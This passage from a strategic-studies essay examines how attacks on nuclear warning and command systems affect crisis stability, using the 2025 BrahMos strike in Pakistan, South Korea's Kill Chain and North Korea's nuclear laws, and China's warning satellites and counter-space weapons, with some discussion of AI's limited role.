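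Kazmi also names Akashteer, an Indian air defence management system that more plausibly uses AI and reportedly helped India during the fighting. It would have helped to stop Pakistani drones and missiles, but it had no part in guiding the BrahMos.

### Thirty to forty-five seconds

In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile flying towards Nur Khan might carry a nuclear warhead. According to Outlook India's *Pakistan PM’s Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike*, he also said that a misjudgement could have led to a retaliatory strike and possibly a full nuclear war. Sanaullah, a politician, did not explain the figure of 30 to 45 seconds, and the essay *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* calls it unverified.

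The BrahMos cruises at up to Mach 2.8, or roughly 0.9 kilometres per second, depending on altitude. At that speed it covers about 27 to 40 kilometres in 30 to 45 seconds. This is only the last part of its flight, because Indian-held territory is at least about 90 kilometres from Rawalpindi. India has not published the launch point.

| Distance from launch to target | Flight time at 0.9 km/s | Share of the flight that 30–45 seconds represents |
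|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 min 51 s | 27–41% |
| 200 km | 3 min 42 s | 14–20% |
| 300 km | 5 min 33 s | 9–14% |
| 450 km | 8 min 20 s | 6–9% |

Sanaullah's figure is plausible if the missile flew low and a radar near the base was the first to detect it. The curve of the Earth hides low-flying missiles, as it hid Ukrainian drones from the Voronezh radars. Over flat ground, a radar can detect a missile at a distance in kilometres of about

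d ≈ 4.12 × (√a + √m)

where a is the height of the antenna and m the height of the missile, both in metres. An antenna 15 metres up would first detect a missile flying at 30 metres when it was 39 kilometres away, about 43 seconds before impact. At the missile's maximum cruising height of 15 kilometres, the same radar could in principle detect it more than 500 kilometres away and track it for the whole flight. The BrahMos can fly either way, and Pakistan has not published its radar tracks.

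More warning would have helped Pakistan move people and aircraft, but it would not have shown whether the warhead was nuclear. Radar measures a missile's position, speed and the strength of its echo, and a missile built to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead can have the same shape and speed with both. Infrared sensors measure the heat of the engine and skin, which is also the same with either warhead. The plutonium or uranium in a nuclear warhead emits gamma rays and neutrons, but air stops them over short distances. Near the ground, a gamma ray of typical energy (one million electronvolts) travels about 130 metres on average before it collides with something. At five kilometres, 38 times that distance, the fraction that arrives without a collision is e⁻³⁸, or about three in a hundred quadrillion.

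Su and colleagues suggest that the short warning time gives Pakistan an incentive to use more AI in its nuclear response. AI might help operators detect a missile sooner and identify its type. But it can't supply information that the sensors didn't collect, so with a faster system operators would face the same uncertainty, only earlier.

### Would Pakistan have thought it nuclear?

Pakistani officers had no sensor that could determine whether the missile was nuclear or conventional, so they had to rely on what they already knew about it. Kazmi argues that they could not safely assume it was conventional. He writes that its payload of 200 to 300 kilograms is enough for a compact nuclear warhead, and that India has assigned its Strategic Forces Command, which controls nuclear delivery systems, at least 42 Su-30 fighters that can carry the missile.

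There is little evidence that the missile has a nuclear role. The manufacturer lists only a conventional warhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, a 2017 US Air Force intelligence report classed both versions it listed as conventional, although many Indian media outlets describe the missile as nuclear-capable. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* notes that Indian analysts also describe their country's cruise missiles as non-nuclear.

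Pakistan also had experience with the BrahMos. On 9 March 2022 one landed at Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. India called it an accident and dismissed three officers, though Kazmi suspects that India fired it deliberately to test Pakistan's reaction. Pakistan summoned India's envoy and called for an investigation instead of firing back. Pakistan also saw India use the missile with conventional warheads on 7 May 2025, three days before the 10 May strike.

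Officers would have had 45 seconds to detect the missile, reach the leadership, get a decision and send an order, which makes a deliberate nuclear reply before impact close to impossible. After impact, the explosion would show whether the warhead was nuclear. Kroenig and Massa would conclude that a sensible leader waits, and this seems right for a single missile, provided that the forces could still receive an order if it destroyed the headquarters. A state that doubts this may give commanders the authority to launch on their own, and the short warning then becomes a real danger. Nothing published shows that Pakistan did so in May, though Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, notes that military doctrines requiring a sudden shift from peace to war strain Pakistan's command system.

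Pakistani officials disagree about how serious the nuclear danger was. Dar said days after the ceasefire that there had been no nuclear concern, while Sanaullah later called the situation "extremely dangerous". Neither statement is reliable, because Dar had a reason to reassure foreign governments and Sanaullah had a reason to dramatise India's recklessness. Pakistan's behaviour is better evidence. It responded with conventional strikes on Indian air bases, much as India had struck Pakistani ones. The announcement about the National Command Authority looks like a signal to outsiders, and Michael Kugelman, a South Asia analyst, told Reuters that it might have been an indirect call for mediation. Clary judged that there was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between the two countries.

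### What each side says about nuclear use

Pakistan keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, mainly to deter India's larger conventional forces. Khalid Kidwai, then head of the SPD, described the conditions for using them in an interview that Italian researchers published in 2002. He said Pakistan might use them if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it from within. Pakistan deliberately leaves the exact thresholds vague. The damage on 10 May was far below any plausible threshold, but Kidwai's list did not cover a conventional attack on Pakistan's nuclear command.

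India's official policy since 2003 has been to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or forces, with an exception for a major chemical or biological attack. A conventional attack does not qualify, however damaging it is. But in 2019 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, suggested that keeping this promise would depend on circumstances. Some analysts also think India is building the means to launch on warning, partly because it has put its Agni ballistic missiles in sealed canisters, which allow warheads to be attached in advance (Su et al.).

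Pakistan's fear of an ambiguous missile depends heavily on whether it believes India's promise. An officer who fully trusted the promise would have little reason to think the first BrahMos in a volley was nuclear. Kazmi dismisses the promise as a "veil", and SPD officers who share his view would be much more worried by the same radar track.

### After the ceasefire

Two days after the fighting stopped, Modi said that India would not tolerate nuclear blackmail and would strike terrorists sheltering behind Pakistan's nuclear weapons. In October 2025, as India's army received BrahMos missiles made in Lucknow, Singh said that all of Pakistan was within their range, according to a Hindi newspaper headline in *Newspaper Clippings* (2025), a digest from India's defence research agency, DRDO. India seems to have concluded that it can attack Pakistani bases without provoking a nuclear reply. Clary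 warned against that conclusion at the time, comparing it to surviving Russian roulette and deciding to play again.

Pakistan has put more effort into conventional missiles. On 13 August 2025 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force, with its own command, for conventional war. Kazmi presents it as a way to separate conventional missiles from nuclear ones. The force also gives Pakistan a way to hit back at Indian bases without nuclear weapons, which mattered because Pakistan had done almost no visible damage to Indian military sites after 7 May. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment made the army chief head of all the armed forces and created a commander of strategic forces, chosen from the army. The amendment further concentrated control of the arsenal in the army, but it also strengthened the army chief at home, and it is unclear how much the strike on Nur Khan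 had to do with it.

Tasleem (2026), in *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan*, writes that the conflict forced the country's strategic elite to accept that nuclear weapons have limits. Kazmi instead calls for stronger second-strike forces, weapons to match India's and continued ambiguity about nuclear use. More conventional options should make early nuclear use less tempting, but they also add to the arms race.

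*Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), from the British think tank BASIC, attributes restraint in past crises between India and Pakistan to "mutual confidence" that neither side will force the other to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation. Pervaiz (2026), in the Stimson Center's *One Year After Pahalgam*, compares the two countries' accounts of the crisis and how the differences could shape the next one. If Indian leaders remember a successful strike on an air base and Pakistani leaders remember a near miss on their nuclear command, mutual confidence will be harder to keep.

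India will face a version of Pakistan's problem as Pakistan's rocket force grows. The two countries agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests because they regarded such missiles as mainly nuclear weapons. But in May 2025 Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India, and Indian radar operators were no better able than their Pakistani counterparts to tell whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

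## South Korea's conventional strike plans and North Korea's 2022 nuclear law

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but for more than a decade it has openly planned to destroy North Korea's missiles with conventional weapons and, if necessary, to kill the North's leaders. Nobody has carried out such a strike, so the evidence here consists of South Korea's declared plans and North Korea's nuclear law. AI would also have its largest role in Korea, because North Korea's missile launchers move and hide, unlike fixed targets such as Voronezh radars and air bases.

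### The three axes

South Korea calls its plan the "three-axis system". Under Kill Chain, it would strike missiles, launchers and command posts pre-emptively if Seoul judged that North Korea was about to fire. Korea Air and Missile Defense would use radars and interceptors to shoot down whatever North Korea launched. Under Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, South Korea would attack the leadership in Pyongyang after a North Korean strike. According to CSIS's *South Korea’s Offensive Military Strategy and Its Dilemma*, Defence Minister Shin Won-sik summed up the approach in October 2023 as "Punish Immediately, Strongly, and Until the end".

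The main weapons are South Korea's Hyunmoo ballistic and cruise missiles. An agreement with the United States limited the range of the ballistic missiles until 2021. The heaviest, the Hyunmoo-5, carries a warhead of about eight tonnes, meant to reach bunkers deep underground. South Korea also launched five reconnaissance satellites between December 2023 and November 2025. Four carry radar, which works at night and through cloud, and one carries optical and infrared cameras. Together they are supposed to pass over a given site about every two hours.

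Bowers and Hiim (2021), in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas*, call this a "conventional counterforce and countervalue strategy" and describe it as unique, since few if any states without nuclear weapons have tried to deter a nuclear-armed enemy this way. Countervalue means threatening what the enemy values most, usually its cities but here the regime's own survival. They explain the strategy as a hedge against abandonment by the United States, since it would give South Korea its own means of deterring the North, however uncertain its effect. In the longer run, the same missiles and sensors would be useful to a South Korean nuclear force, and Bowers (2022), in *A nuclear future and the evolution of the military dynamic*, thought the historic trend pointed towards Seoul building one.

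### Finding a launcher that moves

When the defence ministry presented Kill Chain in the early 2010s, it aimed to complete the sequence in 30 minutes: one to detect a launcher, one to identify it, three to decide whether to strike and 25 to hit it. AI could help with some of these steps much more than others.

| Step | Where AI could save time | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Searching every image as it arrives and flagging likely launchers | A launcher in a tunnel, or one that comes out between satellite passes |
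| Identify | Comparing a vehicle with known shapes and movement patterns | Good decoys, and whether the warhead is nuclear |
| Decide | Matching each target to a weapon and proposing a plan | Whether North Korea really intends to fire |
| Strike | Steering the missile to a launcher that has moved a little | The flight time |

A South Korean ballistic missile would take roughly four minutes to fly 300 kilometres. This estimate assumes a simple arc, for which the flight time is about √(2R/g), where R is the range and g the acceleration due to gravity. Most of the time that AI can save is in analysing images.

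If analysts need 20 minutes to find a launcher in a batch of images, and the decision and the missile's flight take another eight, a launcher moving at 30 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere within 14 kilometres of where it was photographed, an area of about 620 square kilometres. If software cuts the search to one minute, the radius falls to 4.5 kilometres and the area to about 64 square kilometres. The area shrinks about tenfold because it depends on the square of the delay. But 64 square kilometres is still far too much for a conventional warhead to cover, even if the launcher has to keep to the roads. South Korea would need a drone to follow the launcher, or would have to strike it while it stood still to fire.

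The time between satellite passes also limits detection. If a satellite passes every two hours, a launcher that leaves its tunnel for 30 minutes has a one in four chance of being outside during a pass. Software that recognises 95 per cent of visible launchers, where analysts had recognised 60 per cent, would raise the chance of detection from 15 per cent to 24 per cent. Better software alone could not raise it above 25 per cent, but more satellites, drones or ground sensors could.

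Tunnels and decoys cost North Korea less than satellites cost South Korea. Software can log which vehicles enter a tunnel and how often, and a heavy warhead may then collapse the entrance, but neither method works against a tunnel with several exits. Decoys and netting can fool a neural network looking for launchers, as they can at an airfield. North Korea's parades and official photographs provide images for training such a network, but they mostly show launchers in plain view.

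The best-documented attempt to use AI for this work is American. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Pentagon was funding secret research into AI that could help anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers, with one pilot project focused on North Korea. The American military has since used its Maven targeting system in the war with Iran. South Korea made AI the centre of a defence reform plan in 2023, but the plan does not show that its software can already find launchers in North Korea. Su and colleagues cite two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared such tracking technology would threaten their ability to retaliate "once it reaches maturity".

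Even a mature system would struggle to destroy every North Korean launcher. *Lousy Deterrence Options on the Korean Peninsula* (Bowers and Hiim, 2024) reports that North Korea celebrated the delivery of 250 nuclear-capable launchers to front-line units in August 2024. If South Korea destroyed 90 per cent of them, 25 would survive. If it had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independent of the others, two or three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 250 would be about 8 per cent. Not every launcher would carry a nuclear missile, since *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) puts the arsenal at 60 to 100 weapons. But South Korea could not tell which launchers did, just as Pakistani officers could not tell what the BrahMos was carrying.

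### The law of September 2022

North Korea's parliament adopted a law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. It replaced a 2013 law that CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* describes as allowing nuclear use to deter an attack by a nuclear state or to retaliate for one. The new law has 11 sections, and NK News' *North Korea’s new nuclear law drives nail in the coffin of denuclearization* calls it the most detailed official account of how the country commands its nuclear weapons.

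North Korea's 2022 nuclear law opens with a statement that the country opposes all forms of war, according to the summary in NonPro Archive's *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022). Under the law, the main mission of its nuclear weapons is to defend its sovereignty and prevent war. If deterrence fails, their second mission is to repel the attacker and win. The law then lists five situations in which North Korea may use them.

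| Situation | Does an attack that North Korea judges imminent count? |
|---|---|
| An attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | Yes |
| A nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command organisation | Yes |
| A fatal military attack on important strategic sites | Yes |
| A need to stop a war from spreading or dragging on, or to take the initiative in it | No attack required |
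| Another catastrophic threat to the state or people that only nuclear weapons can meet | No attack specified |

The second situation covers Kill Chain almost exactly. It would include a South Korean conventional missile attack on North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, or his command posts, as well as anything Pyongyang interpreted as preparations for one. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), a study of how Kim might control his weapons, calls the law's wording on pre-emption "undoubtedly a reference" to Kill Chain.

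North Korea also promises, as it did in its 2013 law, not to threaten or use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states unless they join a nuclear-armed state in attacking it. This promise gives South Korea little protection, because South Korea is an American ally and would probably fight alongside American forces.

Under the third section of the law, Kim has "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. A state nuclear forces command, whose members he appoints, assists him in making and carrying out decisions about them. If an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike must follow "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance.

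The 38 North study expects "automatically" to mean that units would follow an order Kim has prepared beforehand, firing the missiles they have from sites already chosen at targets already assigned. The word suggests a machine like the Soviet Perimeter system, nicknamed the "dead hand", which could pass on launch orders if the leadership was dead, but the study does not read it that way because the command organisation keeps people in the process. The law does not mention AI, and carrying out such an order does not require it.

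### What the constitution added

In September 2023 North Korea wrote its policy of building up nuclear forces into the constitution, as DW reported. A larger revision followed in March 2026. South Korea's government disclosed the text in May, and North Korea posted it on a state website in November. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* found that the posted text largely matches the one South Korea disclosed.

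Under the new Article 89, Kim commands the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the top state body, and may delegate the authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. The 2023 text gave him command of all armed forces without mentioning nuclear ones.

Specialists disagree about how much this changes. Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats it as North Korea's first mention of delegation and as a possible response to Kill Chain and the retaliation plan. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that North Korea has most likely had such plans for years and that they were already in the 2022 law. The text of that law better supports the Institute for the Study of War, since the 2022 study on 38 North found nothing in it to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority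 to anyone else. A plan that runs without Kim does not give another person authority to decide in his place. 38 North may well be right about secret planning, though.

Some press reports overstated what the constitution says. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026) reported that it now ordered automatic launch if a foreign attack killed Kim. But the wording it quoted comes from the 2022 law, and Article 89 of the constitution only permits delegation.

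The amendment's timing has led some to look for a motive in the events of early 2026. Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, points to the American seizure of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January and the killing of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. North Korea's parliament amended the constitution on 23 March, just over three weeks after Khamenei's death, which is little time to draft a clause on nuclear command but enough to decide to publicise one. Kim could also have drawn a lesson from Iran, whose forces hit the radar in Qatar on the day Khamenei died and kept firing for weeks.

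### If Kim cannot give the order

A decapitation strike is most tempting against a state where one man makes every decision, and Kim's system is close to that. The 38 North study describes five ways he could prepare for such a strike.

| Model | Who acts if Kim is dead or cut off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out an order he prepared earlier | No flexibility, and enemies may doubt that it will work in war |
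| Devolution | A successor he has named | Creates a rival, who might also choose not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Commanders, if he has already decided on a strike and left them the details | He may decide too late, or hand over too early |
| Pre-delegation | Commanders, under conditions set in advance | Officers who know little of the wider situation could fire by mistake |
| Hybrid | Commanders of short-range units only | The dangers of delegation remain in those units |

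The deterrent logic is the same in all five. If killing Kim does not stop the missiles, the South and the United States gain much less by killing him, and he has less reason to fire early for fear of losing the ability to fire. In that narrow sense, a credible arrangement for retaliation after his death makes a crisis safer. The arrangement keeps the arsenal usable but does not protect Kim himself, so the threat of killing him as punishment remains.

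The cost is a higher risk of accident. In most command systems a silent headquarters means that nobody launches. Under an automatic rule, silence can be part of the signal to fire, and headquarters go silent in war for many reasons. Take an invented example in which, on a given day of fighting, there is a 1 per cent chance that a decapitation strike has taken place. Such a strike would cut a missile unit's link to Pyongyang nine times in ten, and ordinary bombing, jamming or equipment failure would cut it on 5 per cent of other days. A unit that loses its link should then put the chance of a decapitation strike at

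0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

So if the unit concluded that Kim was under attack, it would be wrong more than five times in six. Better checks would help, such as requiring the unit to detect explosions in the capital as well, but conventional bombing of Pyongyang would also meet that requirement. A cyber intrusion that shut down a network could produce the same silence without any bombing.

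APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that the new clauses greatly raise the risk of nuclear use through accident, miscalculation and miscommunication. How large that risk is depends on details that North Korea keeps secret, such as whether it stores warheads apart from their missiles. If it does, a unit acting on a mistake could not launch a nuclear strike. In a crisis, Kim would want the warheads mounted and the launchers dispersed, so the risk would be highest then.

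Dispersal adds to the problem because mobile units hiding in remote areas may lose contact with the centre, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The Institute considers the option to delegate necessary but probably not sufficient to keep these units useful, and notes that outsiders do not know whether Kim would delegate. The 38 North study cites his frequent replacement of senior officers as a sign that he trusts few of them. In *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (Kwon, 2026), Park Won-gon, a professor at Ewha Womans University in Seoul, says Article 89 could still allow a nuclear response if Kim were unable to decide.

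### Does the threat deter?

Bowers and Hiim argued in 2021, before the law existed, that South Korea's strategy faces serious technical and operational obstacles and harms both arms race stability and crisis stability. A state that fears losing its missiles builds more of them and makes them harder to find. In a crisis, fear of losing its missiles or its leader gives North Korea a reason to act early. Bowers and Hiim concluded that talks between Washington and Pyongyang alone would fail, because any agreement would also have to deal with the South's growing conventional advantage. The United States might have to persuade South Korea to give up some offensive weapons.

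A group of South Korean officers who had worked on deterrence policy replied in War on the Rocks' *South Korea's Conventional Forces Buildup* that these forces strengthen stability and are essential to the alliance as the North builds its arsenal. Bowers and Hiim's idea of a hedge helps explain a good argument for this view. North Korea's long-range missiles are meant to make Washington hesitate before defending Seoul, an effect Han calls "decoupling". Kim may doubt that an American president would risk Los Angeles, but he has less reason to doubt that South Korea would strike back after an attack on its own cities.

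Events since 2021 fit Bowers and Hiim's prediction fairly well. North Korea has more launchers, a law that explicitly addresses the decapitation threat, and the authority to delegate launch decisions. By Acton's reasoning, arrangements to launch without the leader are evidence that attacks on command systems raise nuclear risks. Kroenig and Massa could reply that Pyongyang is publicizing the danger to deter an attack and may never hand over real authority. Both arguments may be true, since publicizing the danger deters more effectively if the arrangements exist.

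But Kill Chain explains only part of the law. The fourth situation in which the law allows nuclear use, taking the initiative in a war, is unrelated to protecting Kim. Han describes North Korean exercises simulating tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. A state that plans to fight this way would probably want many short-range nuclear missiles whatever Seoul did, so South Korean restraint would remove only part of its motive.

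The two offensive axes also affect Kim differently. The threat to kill him after he uses nuclear weapons gives him a reason not to use them, while Kill Chain gives him a reason to use them quickly, because Seoul would act on signs of an imminent launch. North Korea's law likewise allows it to act on signs of an imminent strike. If Kim moves launchers out of their tunnels to protect them, South Korea will see preparations to fire. If South Korea readies its missiles in response, Kim will see preparations for the kind of strike his law allows him to preempt. Faster software shortens the time either side has to notice the mistake. Kroenig and Massa count dispersal among the sensible alternatives to nuclear use for a leader who fears a strike, but in Korea it could trigger that strike.

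Their other alternatives, such as negotiating or surrendering, also depend on Kim expecting to survive, and Seoul has spent years telling him that he would not. It would help if he could tell the South's retaliation plan from its pre-emptive one, but both rely on the same missiles, and CSIS finds it uncertain whether Pyongyang sees the South's intentions as defensive.

### Japan

Su and colleagues write that Japan "may seek" cyber and electronic weapons, among other means, to use against an adversary's radars and communications, and that these weapons could disrupt parts of the adversary's nuclear command system. They add that China or North Korea could see this as escalatory.

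Japan's policy is more modest so far. In December 2022 the government decided to acquire "counterstrike capability", meaning long-range missiles that could hit an enemy's launch sites after an attack on Japan or, in some cases, on a close ally. In 2025 parliament also gave the police and the military powers to disable servers used in cyberattacks. Neither measure targets nuclear command systems, but an adversary could still worry, because missiles that can reach launch sites can also reach radars.

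SIPRI cites a Chinese reaction from March 2025, an article in the military newspaper PLA Daily whose headline warns of Japan becoming a "warlike nation". The article appeared seven months before SIPRI published its suggestion. It is evidence that China's military distrusts Japanese rearmament in general, but the idea of a Japanese campaign against Chinese or North Korean nuclear command remains SIPRI's speculation.

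## China's missile-warning network and weapons against satellites

Unlike Ukraine and Iran, China and the United States have nuclear weapons, so either could follow an attack on the other's warning system with a nuclear strike. Neither is known to have attacked the other's warning satellites, so this section relies on what each has built and how each might use it. China could be either the target or the attacker, because its nuclear plans increasingly depend on a small number of warning satellites and it has developed several weapons that could disable American ones.

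### From late retaliation to early warning counterstrike

For about half a century China planned to retaliate only after a nuclear attack had landed. It had around 200 warheads, stored them apart from the missiles and promised not to use them first. A few extra minutes of warning would have made no difference to that plan, according to *Launch on warning*, an analysis on the Polish defence news site Defence24.

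The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has since developed a concept it calls "early warning counterstrike", in which China would fire after its sensors detected incoming nuclear missiles but before the first warhead exploded. The force that ran China's land-based missiles ordered more research on the idea in 2010, before the main expansion of the arsenal and long before AI-guided drones. The arsenal was then still small enough for one strike to threaten most of it. In 2013 a Chinese military textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, allowed a launch as soon as China was certain that nuclear missiles were on their way.

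Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, concluded that China now has what it needs for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture: sensors that can detect and track an attack, forces that can fire at short notice, and a command system that can process the warning and pass on an order. But they did not think the PLA had yet changed its posture. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes China as "likely adopting" launch-on-warning.

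The physical evidence is strongest for the missiles. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel intercontinental missiles. In December 2024 it fired several missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a counterstrike would require. Defence24 reports that the Rocket Force, which now runs the missiles, keeps some of them on constant alert. In one reported drill, a brigade fired its missile and dispersed its equipment a minute before the enemy warheads were due. According to Anews' *Pentagon warns of rising Chinese threat to homeland* (2025), China's foreign ministry accused the Pentagon of exaggerating to justify American military budgets.

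China still promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Taken literally, the promise rules out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack on a radar or satellite. Chinese officials and military writers have disagreed about whether it also rules out early warning counterstrike. The 2013 textbook treated a launch before impact as consistent with the promise, since the enemy would already have attacked. But in 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that early warning counterstrike violated the promise and urged all nuclear powers to abandon the concept. CGSR thinks China's leaders would probably consider dropping the promise if they faced an existential threat.

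### A network with little to spare

China's warning satellites, like the American SBIRS satellites, detect the heat of rising missiles. Estimates of how many China has range from three to five. The Chinese satellites are geostationary, orbiting 36,000 kilometres above the equator and staying over the same point. Logan and Saunders also count at least seven large ground-based radars at six sites. Chinese reports put the radars' range at about 4,000 kilometres.

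Defence24 warns that with so few satellites, the loss of one could blind the whole system. Geometry supports this for a launch from the American mainland. A geostationary satellite can see the ground only within about 81° of arc from the point beneath it. The arc ψ to any place follows from

cos ψ = cos φ × cos Δλ

where φ is the latitude of the place and Δλ is its difference in longitude from the satellite. The American silos in Montana are at about 47.5° north, roughly 134° of longitude from the South China Sea, where one of the Chinese satellites reportedly sits. That makes ψ about 118°, too far for the satellite to detect a launch even after the missile has climbed a few hundred kilometres. Another reported position, over the Indian Ocean, is further away still. Only a satellite over the Pacific could watch those silos, so if China has just one there, it has no spare. The other satellites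 might still detect missiles that submarines fired from waters closer to Asia.

Without its Pacific satellite, China would lose more than half its warning time. The satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, which leaves about 26 of the missile's 30 minutes of flight. If the missile covers 10,000 kilometres at a steady speed, it crosses the last 4,000 in 12 minutes. A radar near the target would therefore give at most 12 minutes' warning, and less if the curve of the Earth hid the missile at first. A radar closer to the missile's route could add a few minutes. An order to fire must reportedly come from both the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the top of the Communist Party. Defence24 calls it practically impossible to assemble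 both in under half an hour.

An attacker can thus do a lot of damage by disabling one or two satellites, which makes them tempting targets. The radars are tempting because they also support missile defence and other non-nuclear operations, so American commanders in a war over Taiwan would have a conventional reason to destroy them.

Damage to the warning network would matter most for the silos. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* models an American first strike in which no more than two or three Chinese intercontinental missiles survive, even if China fills all its new silos. CSIS argues that the silos add little to China's ability to retaliate unless it can launch their missiles on warning. Defence24 disagrees, arguing that the larger arsenal would survive a strike better than ever, but it gives no numbers. The CSIS figure depends on the model's assumptions, but Chinese planners have reason to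 prepare for the worse result. If they do, they would expect the loss of the warning network to remove most of the silos' value.

It is also hard to tell which satellites belong to the network. China launches its warning satellites under the name "communication technology test satellites". According to ECNS's *China launches communication technology test satellite 26A* (2026), the official purpose of a June 2026 launch was communications, broadcasting and data transmission. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) suspects that satellites in the same series, which now numbers 27, can harm other spacecraft, according to The Tribune's *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026). In a war, American commanders might attack one of these satellites as a suspected weapon and mistakenly hit part of China's nuclear warning system.

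### Who checks the alarm

China has the satellites and radars to confirm an attack by both heat and radar echo, as American operators do. But Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, written for the Washington think tank the Jamestown Foundation, judge from Chinese technical writing that China probably does not require both kinds of confirmation. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese publications on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missing an attack, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. The Rocket Force also praised an official for removing security checks that slowed command.

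AI is used in missile warning for data fusion, in which software, often using machine learning, combines measurements from many sensors into a single assessment of whether an object is a ballistic missile. This can filter out noise, save time and keep the system working when one sensor fails, but it may also hide which measurements led to the result. Suppose a satellite and a radar each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would do so on the same day only about once in a million days. An officer who sees the two reports side by side has that protection, but one who sees only a fused score may not, because a strong false signal from one sensor could determine the score.

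Their conclusion is plausible but rests partly on a lack of public information about China's rules for confirming an attack, which a military would have good reason to keep secret. Richter and Tom say they cannot judge with high confidence. Chinese experts also know the danger of false alarms. In 2021 a writer in the PLA Daily cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation, and in 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have an automated retaliation system.

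### Disabling a satellite

The US Department of Defense is almost certain that the PLA plans to attack satellites from the ground and from orbit in a war with the United States. Published American assessments describe four main methods besides cyber operations.

| Method | What China has done | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | Destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007; launched an object to 30,000 km in 2013, probably to develop a weapon for high orbits | Permanent, with debris |
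| Close-approach craft | Used a satellite with robotic arms to tow away a dead one in 2022; flew others within 10 km of foreign spacecraft | From inspection to permanent damage |
| Jamming | Deployed ground-based jammers against communications and navigation | Ends when the jamming stops |
| Laser | Deployed several ground-based lasers that can affect satellites in low orbit | Temporary blinding or permanent damage |

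Most American missile-warning satellites are in geostationary orbit, and others follow long elliptical paths that take them high above the Earth. In the older generation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, infrared light from a missile's exhaust entered through an opening in a sunshade and fell on an array of detector cells, 6,000 of them in the last version. A laser of the right wavelength, aimed into the same opening, can overwhelm the detectors or burn them out.

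Distance still gives American warning satellites some protection. China's current lasers and operational anti-satellite missiles threaten satellites in low orbit, and the DIA expects lasers that can reach higher orbits only by the late 2020s. China's close-approach craft are a more immediate concern because one of them, TJS-3, has already approached foreign satellites in geostationary orbit several times. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an American air-power think tank, warned that the American warning satellites lacked sufficient defences and followed predictable orbits.

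China is probably developing jammers for the extremely high frequency band, which American AEHF satellites use for communications. A Chinese commander who jammed those satellites to cut off American ships near Taiwan would also disrupt one of several routes for sending an American nuclear order.

Chinese strategists appear to see weapons with temporary effects as safer. CGSR (2025) finds that China increasingly favours weapons that do not physically destroy satellites because they carry less risk of escalation, and the DIA reports that PLA researchers consider space weapons more controllable than nuclear ones. That reasoning is weaker for warning satellites than for navigation satellites. An attacker planning a nuclear first strike would need to blind the victim for only half an hour, so a laser that does no lasting harm would look just as alarming at the time as a weapon that destroys the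 satellite.

The PLA has trained against the American satellites despite their dual role. The Washington Times (2024) described a Chinese military study in which one of the PLA's commands practised interfering with warning satellites like SBIRS. This fits Acton's prediction that China would have strong conventional reasons to attack them, and counts against Kroenig and Massa's idea that entanglement protects such equipment, though a drill is weaker evidence than an attack would be.

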